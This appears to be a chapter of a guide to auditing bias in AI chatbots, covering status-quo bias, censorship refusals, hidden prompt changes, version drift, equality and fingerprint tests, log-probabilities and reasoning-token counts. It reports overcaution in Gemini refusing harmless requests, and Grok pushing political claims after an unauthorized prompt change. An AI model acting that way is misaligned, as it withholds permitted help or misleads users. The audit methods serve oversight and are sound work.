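The auditor also has to consider which side wants change. In the gun example, the left wants a new law and the right wants to keep things as they are, so a model that favors the status quo would seem to lean right. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović measured this tendency in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their dilemmas, in which a political staffer asks whether to make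 wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presenting each plan once as new and once as existing. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. The researchers report that the odds of backing a plan were 7.5 times higher if it already existed, but the two averages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios or chatbots. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

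Chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of bias toward the status quo. Wynes told the University of Waterloo that this bias might be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice (*AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026).

Wording may account for some of the effect. PsyPost describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which models tended to answer "no" even when researchers rephrased the question so that "no" meant the opposite. In the wind turbine example, the chatbot in effect said "no" both to introducing the pause and to repealing it. To separate a bias toward "no" from a preference for the status quo, an auditor can also ask whether to keep the existing policy, since a model that prefers the status quo would answer "yes".

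A political audit that asked only about new carbon taxes and new gun laws could therefore make a model look more right-wing than it is, and one that asked only about repealing them could make it look more left-wing. The left-wing and right-wing positions should each defend the existing policy in half of the pairs.

### Refusals and censorship

A model can also favor one side by declining to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that China's censors had removed from social media. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

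BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

Besides refusing some questions, models answered others inaccurately. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. BaiChuan refused most often, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. An auditor would therefore rank DeepSeek and BaiChuan differently depending on whether they counted only refusals or only errors.

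Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image. To test whether the law was the likely cause of the refusals, Pan and Xu examined other explanations. If censored Chinese training text were responsible, the models should have refused much less in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have done badly on less sensitive questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 such topics. ChatGLM, released before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused least of the four, though its academic origins may also explain that.

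Pan and Xu acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove the law caused the refusals. The law is still the best explanation, particularly since China's internet regulator has publicly described making companies improve how they block political content. The results are also fairly old for this field and come mostly from APIs, whereas on Ernie Bot's own website, some questions made the whole conversation disappear.

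Tests of left-right slant should also report refusals separately. If a model refuses to criticize one party's politicians but criticizes the other's, ratings of its answers alone won't show the difference. If it refuses for both parties, it will look balanced even though it hasn't answered.

### Hidden changes at Google and xAI

Developers can change a model's political behavior without announcing it. In February 2024, some users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got images that included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users got US Founding Fathers who weren't White. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also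 become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Anyone could repeat the requests and confirm the pattern while the feature was running. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had trained the image model to behave this way or whether other software was adding words to users' requests. Raghavan's word "tuned" could mean either. Some users got Gemini to describe the added words, but chatbots sometimes make up descriptions of their own instructions.

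Outsiders had better evidence about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it answers posts publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The dated replies showed that the change was sudden and affected many topics, which suggested a new instruction rather than new training. xAI soon confirmed that someone had altered Grok's system prompt without authorization to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or give a motive, and outsiders couldn't check its account.

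xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts. When Grok praised Hitler in July, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But xAI blamed other instructions, which it said a software update had mistakenly brought back into use for 16 hours. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders trace a change only if the developer publishes all the instructions the model receives.

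### Whether a neutral midpoint exists

An auditor needs a political center from which to measure a model's slant. A questionnaire's designers choose its center, and a center based on average public opinion differs between countries and changes over time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as they did without the instruction, and that those answers scored as libertarian-left. Either the models' answers were not centrist or the test's center is in the wrong place, and an auditor can't tell which from the scores.

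Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree, so auditors should measure whether both sides approve of an answer equally, rather than fix a center in advance. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people choose rules as if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would want an answer that treated both fairly.

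The obvious objection is that an accurate answer will please people on one side less if many of them believe something untrue. Stray and colleagues therefore limited their test to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Many real political questions involve both. Some people also reject balance itself. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" after reading a balanced answer about school vouchers.

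The primer *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and critics who consider neutrality an ill-posed and potentially harmful goal. It also notes that Anthropic seeks even-handedness between the two sides, while OpenAI seeks objectivity. Each company's own bias score therefore reflects its own idea of neutrality.

The critics are probably right that no single midpoint works for every question, but an auditor can detect some kinds of slant without one. For example, people in both parties may think an answer favors Democrats, or a model may write a speech for one side but refuse to write one for the other.

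### What the US government asks of vendors

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name Gemini, but the description matches the 2024 episode. Outsiders never established that training caused that episode.

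Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The neutrality rule depends partly on intent and disclosure, which output tests can't measure. A secret instruction to promote one party would clearly break the rule, but a left lean that a model picked up from its training text might not.

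The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report violations. For some uses, an agency may also ask about training, system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

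The memo sets no pass mark and doesn't define a politically neutral answer. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and that complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government. Her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that told the budget office Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" claims among other examples. She reports that the government kept expanding its use of Grok anyway. The memo's limited disclosure rules protect trade secrets, but they leave an agency that doesn't run its own tests dependent on what the vendor tells it.

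The policy is still in force in December 2026. The memo is due to lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since written a standard contract clause for AI. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA incorporated some public comments and issued the clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026) gives its effective date as 19 October in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*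 that the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the same two principles later that month.

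## Knowing which system gave the answer

A federal agency that tests a chatbot before buying it and again a year later may be testing two different systems under one name. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with closed models. Versions change or disappear (the versioning problem). Outsiders can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the prompts, filters and tools around it (the credit assignment problem). Developers withhold information that many studies need (the information restriction problem). Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models in a hiring study and found that only the oldest favored White and male applicants. All three problems affect that study.

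### Versions that change or disappear

OpenAI gives many models both an undated name, which can later point to a newer version, and dated names for fixed versions, called snapshots. Gao and colleagues date their oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to May 2023. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the undated name gpt-3.5-turbo with the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, from January 2024. If the researchers used the undated name in 2026, they probably tested that snapshot, which is only weeks older than the next model in their study. The gaps they measured would still be valid, but they would be weaker evidence that bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 models. The test probably can't be rerun on that snapshot, because OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026.

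More audits will soon be impossible to repeat. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini in its API on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Several of the studies of hiring, political slant and blame described above used these models. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the GPT-4o models, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

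A company can also remove a model from its product but keep it in the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged, and it did the same with GPT-5.1 in March (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). An auditor who tested GPT-4o through the API that summer was testing a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

### Hidden parts and missing information

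Gao and colleagues wrote their own system prompt, but they reached the models through Together AI, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, services that host models or pass requests to hosts. A host can compress a model, add instructions or filter its answers. The gap the researchers measured therefore applies to the hosted version, and the same model on another host might show a different gap.

Chat products add more layers. Michaelov and colleagues list web search, hidden reasoning, memories of the user's past chats and the rule for picking the next token. They see no reliable way to separate these layers from the model unless the developer offers the bare model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, or lets customers control everything around it.

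Limited access to a model's output probabilities restricts what an auditor can measure. An auditor can't reliably learn how close a rejected applicant came to being accepted by asking the model, because the model has no direct access to these probabilities, and the number it writes may have little to do with them. Some APIs return log-probabilities for the most likely words, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of whichever word the user chooses.

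### What a closed model can show

Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by the access each one requires. The verdicts in the table are theirs, and the second column illustrates each goal with a bias audit.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Show that a product favored one group in a particular test | Yes | Yes |
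| Producing candidate solutions that people can verify | Have a model draft fairer job ads for people to check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Estimate the group gap an employer should expect | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is mitigated | Yes |
| Comparison | Find out which of two models has the smaller gap | Only in principle, if the versioning and credit assignment problems are mitigated | Yes |
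| Explanation from behavior | Infer from outputs which design choice caused the gap | Only in principle, if all three problems are mitigated | Yes |
| Explanation from internal mechanisms | Find the internal values that produce the gap | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

The distinction between the first goal and the third matters most to an auditor. "On 3 March, this product accepted fewer of these 500 applications under Black-sounding names" is an existence proof, and it stays true even if the developer later changes the product. By contrast, "This product disfavors Black applicants" is an evaluation, because it implies that the product will continue to do so.

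### The prime-number study of 2023

The best-known study of version changes had nothing to do with bias. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each whether 500 numbers, such as 17077, were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. (Michaelov and colleagues put the change at "up to 60%", but these figures imply changes of 95 and 79 percentage points.)

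GPT-4's default answer had changed, which many readers mistook for a decline in its mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors, and a test made up only of primes couldn't distinguish a new default answer from a loss of ability.

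Another of the study's results had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

A bias score can mislead in the same way if "no difference" is the right answer to every question, because a new version that gives that answer more often will look fairer. Wang, Phan and colleagues avoid this by also including questions where the right answer is that there is a difference.

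Changing the default can also shrink a group gap without making the model treat names more equally. Suppose a name adds 0.4 to the log odds of a "yes". If a model accepts 50% of applicants under the other name, it will accept about 60% under this one, a gap of 10 points. If an update makes the model more lenient, so that it accepts 95% under the other name, the same effect raises acceptance to only 96.6%, a gap of 1.6 points. An auditor who looked only at the gap would report that the developer had removed most of the bias. Auditors should therefore report acceptance rates alongside gaps when they compare versions. If a name's effect on the log odds stays the same, a new default can't reverse the gap's direction, so it wouldn't explain the reversal that Gao and colleagues found.

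In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) discussed a study of whether ChatGPT has a liberal bias and asked whether such measurements reflect something in the model or are an artifact of the prompt. An auditor who sees a model's political score change between versions faces the same question, and should test both versions with several prompts while both are still available.

### Testing whether two systems are the same

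An auditor can test for a change directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing* (a different Gao from the hiring study), give a method that needs only text outputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 openings from Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference system, P, and ten from the system under test, Q. The temperature has to be above zero, because the test compares the whole spread of answers.
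3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character. This count, k, is their similarity.
4. Average k over pairs of answers from P, over pairs from Q, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. Then calculate

distance = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

5. Mix up the labels P and Q at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

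Suppose two answers from P match at 20 positions on average, two from Q at 22, and one from each at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If P and Q were the same system, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test also detected further training more than half the time, even when the researchers trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. A bias auditor can therefore use prompts unrelated to bias to detect that a developer has retrained a model.

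Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from summer 2024 against Meta's published weights, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Amazon's version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on all three sets of prompts, while Together AI's passed on all three. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which didn't see the results before publication.) The hiring study used both companies' services and found its largest racial gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The 2024 failures are a good reason to record the host of every model, though they don't show that anything was wrong with the hiring study's result two years later.

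Failing the test doesn't prove that a host cheated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, apparently because they ran on different software. It also found that the test usually had only about a 5% chance of detecting quantization in smaller models, so a pass may mean very little.

Auditors can check whether a closed model has changed by comparing its API's current answers with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) takes this approach and counts a new system prompt as a change, which suits a bias audit because system prompts affect bias. If an API returns log-probabilities, they can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

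### Fingerprints from obscure facts

Many people buy access to closed models through resellers, who can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this called knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, which uses facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and on very obscure ones a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions in between, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give a different one.

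The auditor first uses the official API to generate obscure numerical facts, asks it about each one several times under different settings, and keeps the questions that get consistent answers. The auditor then asks the official API those questions again, measures how often the new answers differ from the stored ones, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate. Finally, the auditor asks the reseller's API the same questions and uses a binomial test to check whether its answers differ from the stored ones more often than that limit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers through the official API differed 1.3% of the time on 224 questions, which gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. Answers from one reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed 13.4% of the time, far too often to be chance.

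Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that a reseller would have a motive to make, such as serving a cheaper model, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. They then checked 28 models offered by six resellers and flagged seven, six of them sold as Claude. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

They also tried both methods on systems with varied role prompts, temperatures and added documents. In 30 comparisons of a model with itself, KBF raised no false alarms and the equality test raised 29, so KBF is the better choice for checking a reseller. But a bias auditor needs to know when the system prompt changes, and KBF is designed to ignore most such changes. It may also miss retraining that changes how a model treats people but not its recall of boiling points. The equality test is therefore better for monitoring a closed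 model during a bias audit, provided that the auditor uses the same settings every time.

KBF's results over time are still somewhat reassuring about the versioning problem. All 16 models gave consistent answers for seven weeks. At nine weeks, two had shifted, one of them only marginally. After 179 days, the researchers retested 11 and found a change in one, GLM-5, whose disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Large unannounced changes to a named API model appear to be uncommon, though Michaelov and colleagues are right that outsiders can't assume stability.

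### Why a passed test is not a certificate

If an API's answers in June differ from its answers in March by more than chance allows, an auditor can tell that something has changed without knowing which system gave either set. Certifying that an API serves a particular model is harder, because the auditor needs a reference known to come from that model. *DiFR* (2025) describes the equality test as a comparison with a "trusted distribution". Anyone can get one for Llama by running Meta's weights, but the only reference for GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's own API. If OpenAI had served a compressed version since launch, the March and June answers would match, and the test would not detect the compression.

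Even with a good reference, a pass means only that the test produced too little evidence of a difference. All nine quantized versions that Fang and colleagues tried passed the standard test, although a more sensitive one distinguished several of them from the original. A dishonest host could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. And a match on one date doesn't rule out a later change.

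### Products that nobody can take apart

But the public uses the whole product. An applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of her name loses the interview whether the cause was the weights, a system prompt or a filter. Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend open-weight models wherever possible for research on language models, but say that studies of effects on people and society should generally use the systems people use. Even a single demonstration of a harmful behavior can matter.

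Auditors can avoid much of the credit assignment problem by naming the product in their claim. "ChatGPT's website gave these answers on these dates" is a claim about the whole system, so the auditor doesn't have to say which part was responsible. But the auditor then can't explain the bias or tell the developer what to fix. The versioning problem also remains, and is probably worse for a website than for an API snapshot, since a developer can change the prompt, the filters and the model separately.

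### The audit record

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that make general claims about a model. The criteria include whether the system is clearly identified, stable and available for others to check. Closed models usually do not meet these criteria, but good records reduce the resulting problems.

| What to keep | Details |
|---|---|
| Version string | The exact name requested and any version name the API returns; for a chat product, the name on the screen |
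| Dates | The time of every request, with the time zone |
| Interface | Website, developer's API or another host; type of account; whether memory and web search were on |
| Settings | System prompt, temperature, length limit, reasoning level |
| Full outputs | Every answer in full, including refusals and answers that the scoring software couldn't read |
| Control set | The same prompts, repeated with the same settings before, during and after the audit |

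Publishing a model's full outputs lets other people find mistakes in a study after the model is no longer available. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, which made it easy for Narayanan and Kapoor to discover that every number in the questions was prime.

A control set of 25 neutral prompts with ten answers each would match the equality test's design. The auditor should add some matched pairs from the audit, because neutral prompts can show that the system changed but not whether its bias did. An auditor who checks once a month with a threshold of 0.05 has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the system doesn't change. A threshold of 0.01 cuts that to 11% but makes real changes harder to detect. If the control answers change, the auditor should report the results from before and after the change separately.

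The order of the requests matters too. If an auditor sends every application under name A in the morning and every one under name B in the afternoon, an update at noon could look like bias. If the auditor instead sends the two versions of each application one right after the other, and varies which goes first, an update will affect both names about equally.

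## What more can be learned from outputs alone

Even an auditor with good records has a limited number of requests, and each may return only a yes or a no. Researchers have tried to learn more through the same interface by choosing each question based on earlier answers and by measuring how much a model writes before it answers. Others have recruited hundreds of people to help judge the results.

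### Choosing the next question

A matched-pair test usually fixes its inputs in advance. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, instead let each batch of answers determine the next batch of questions. Their method, BAFA, estimates whether a model is less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a model scores online comments for toxicity. Pick one toxic and one harmless comment about Black people at random. The chance that the toxic one gets the higher score is called the AUC, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. BAFA estimates

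AUC gap = AUC for group A − AUC for group B

This differs from the group gap in a matched-pair test because the two groups' comments aren't identical, so the auditor has to know which ones are really toxic. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of texts (about 50,000 in the study), each marked with its group and the right answer. Send a small representative sample to the model and record its scores.
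2. On your own computer, train small language models to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. Many different small models would fit the answers so far. Look for two extremes: the one with the largest AUC gap across the whole pool and the one with the smallest.
3. Treat those two gaps as the upper and lower bounds, and their midpoint as the estimate. Stop if the bounds are close enough together.
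4. Otherwise, find the texts on which the two small models disagree most, send those to the real model (16 at a time worked well) and return to step 2.

Suppose the bounds after 100 answers are 0.06 and 0.18, and the two small models score one sarcastic comment at 0.2 and 0.9. Whatever score the real model gives that comment, at least one of the small models will no longer fit the real model's answers, so the bounds will usually tighten.

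Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random but keeps each group's share the same as in the pool. The table shows how many queries each needed before its average error fell below a target.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier, biased on purpose | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier, biased on purpose | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
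| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professors from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professors from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a classifier that the researchers had trained on falsified labels. The figure of 5,956 is uncertain (95% interval 1,268 to 7,652). On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold.

Even that is less useful than it looks. GPT-4.1-mini's true gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed "no gap" without sending any queries would be within 0.05. The researchers also relied on knowing the true gap to tell when the error had fallen below the target. A real auditor has to use the bounds to decide when to stop, and for GPT-4.1-mini the true gap lay between them just 33% of the time, compared with 95% for the biased classifier. The true gap was usually close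 to the bounds, but Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating them as a guarantee when the small models are built differently from the audited one. With a closed model, the auditor usually can't know how different they are.

Each run also took about four hours on a graphics processor, and that time may well cost more than the 1,400 requests the run saved. BAFA is most useful when a developer caps the number of requests, or when each request is slow and expensive.

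The idea behind it could still help with a matched-pair test. An auditor could identify the borderline résumés from early answers and use most of the remaining requests to test them. The auditor would then need to weight the results by the share of all résumés that are borderline. If a fifth are borderline, with a gap of 10 points among them and no gap among the rest, the gap across all applicants is 2 points.

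### Which developers still return log-probabilities

GPT-4.1-mini's scores in that study were confidence figures that it wrote out on request. Log-probabilities are a more direct measure. Suppose a model's log-probability for "yes" is −0.22 under one name and −0.29 under another. These correspond to probabilities of 80% and 75%, so two requests reveal a gap of about five points on that résumé. An auditor who could only count answers would need about 1,600 requests per name to measure each probability with a standard error of one point. (Log-probabilities usually vary a little between identical requests, so it's still worth averaging a few.)

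Few of the strongest closed models still offer log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request them while a model is reasoning. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working from one day to the next. When a customer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Users' reports conflict on whether Gemini 2.5 still returns them.

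According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The evidence on whether xAI's Grok returns them is mixed. The software library Pydantic has a setting for requesting them, but the sample reply in Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* contains none. Across the wider market, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found in 2025 that 23% of the model endpoints it could reach returned log-probabilities.

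An auditor who relies on log-probabilities should also collect ordinary answers, in case the developer withdraws the feature during the audit. If log-probabilities are available only with reasoning turned off, the results may not apply to an employer who leaves it on. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, one gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Auditors are losing control of temperature as well. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any value below 1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept the setting while reasoning. Auditors who used to set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation now have to run each prompt several times instead.

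### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of that text may reveal bias that the answer doesn't. The idea comes from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words. If someone takes longer to pair women's names with career words than with family words, psychologists interpret the delay as a sign of a stereotype. Lee and Lai (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026) counted the reasoning tokens that five models used on pairings that fit or broke gender stereotypes. Most used more tokens on pairings that broke the stereotypes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more on pairings that fit them.

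An auditor could run a test of this kind in four steps:

1. Write a sorting task in two versions, one that fits the stereotype and one that breaks it, using the same words.
2. Run both versions many times in random order, with the same reasoning settings, and record the number of reasoning tokens and whether the answer was correct.
3. Subtract the average logarithm of the count for the fitting version from that for the breaking version. A difference of 0.1 means about 10% more tokens. Logarithms stop a few very long answers from dominating the result.
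4. Do the same with pairings that break an expectation unrelated to people, such as insects with pleasant words.

The fourth step matters because unfamiliar pairings may simply be harder. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they get a question, and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. They call this guess an "internal bias", but don't mean social bias. The guess could come from a gender stereotype, which would support reading extra tokens as a sign of social bias. But it could also come from any other misleading association, and only a comparison with non-social pairings can separate the two.

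Training against bias could also lengthen the reasoning. If a model's reasoning includes a check on whether it's fair to pair women with family words, it will use more tokens on the stereotypical version, which is the pattern Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. In a model with both a stereotype and this kind of check, the two effects could cancel out and leave no difference in token counts.

More reasoning can even go with less bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a word association test in which a model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. For gender and careers, the score would be

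score = share of career words assigned to men + share of family words assigned to women − 1

A score of 0 means no overall stereotype, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical group. Turning on reasoning reduced bias in some cases but not others. The score is easier to interpret than a token count because it measures what the model chose. A difference in token counts doesn't show that anyone got a worse answer, so auditors should treat it as a reason to test the model's decisions on the same subject.

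Auditors could read the reasoning to find out why it was longer, but developers increasingly hide it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic now omits even the summary by default on many models. Auditors can still measure the reasoning's length, because Anthropic charges for all of it, as its *Extended thinking* explains, and Google Cloud reports the number of reasoning tokens for Grok without separate reasoning text. Where the bill combines reasoning and answer, auditors can ask for one-word answers so that the total mostly reflects the reasoning. An auditor could therefore find the same reversed pattern in a newer Claude model but couldn't check the full text for an explanation.

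Even the full text of a model's reasoning might not show how it reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says there is no guarantee that such text is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training method encourages models to report their reasoning faithfully.

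### Recruiting many judges

A large group of people may notice problems that one research team would overlook. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this idea to AI agents, which make everyday decisions on someone's behalf. An automated search found the cases of bias, and 500 people, who didn't test any models themselves, then judged which cases most deserved review.

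The search started from an official US list of daily activities, such as caring for a sick child. The researchers paired 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 combinations. For each, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options. It also invented 20 people from each group and chose an option as each of them. The measure of bias was

gap = highest group's share choosing an option − lowest group's share

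The researchers kept a scenario if its gap had a p-value below 0.05, and allowed up to three attempts per combination. Two of them then read the scenarios without knowing which trait each one tested, to find wording that revealed the trait. They excluded 26 scenarios for such wording and three for incoherence, which left 506.

In one case, a character wakes up with a painful rash and can book one clinic through an app or call another. GPT-5.4 chose the app for 18 of the 20 Asian characters and none of the 20 Native American characters. In another case, only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with all of the other characters. In almost half of the cases, every member of at least one group made the same choice.

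Chance can't explain most of this. If group membership never mattered, three attempts at each of the 804 combinations, with a threshold of 0.05, would produce at most about 115 cases. Alexander and colleagues reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' relative order reappeared in 93% and 94% of them. But the reruns used the same characters, whose backgrounds and preferences GPT-5.4 had written. If it had written the Native American characters as people who dislike apps, any model would tend to keep them off the app. The stereotype might then come from how GPT-5.4 writes characters, and an agent working for a real Native American user might not show it. Because the search deliberately looked for gaps, the number of cases doesn't show how common gaps are.

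The 500 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. About half were White, just over half had a degree, and liberals outnumbered conservatives about two to one. They made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases from the 306. When two participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Even so, their combined choices singled out 70 cases as clearly higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices. Participants gave priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where a whole group acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology.

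Some participants accepted stereotypes that they shared. In one case, a stranger tried the front door, and GPT-5.4 set off an outdoor siren for 16 of 20 women but 3 of 20 men. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it fit how women would behave. Participants gave the lowest priority overall to cases about gender identity, including one in which every non-binary character made the same choice. An auditor can use a crowd's ranking to decide what to check first, but a low rank is not evidence that a case is harmless.

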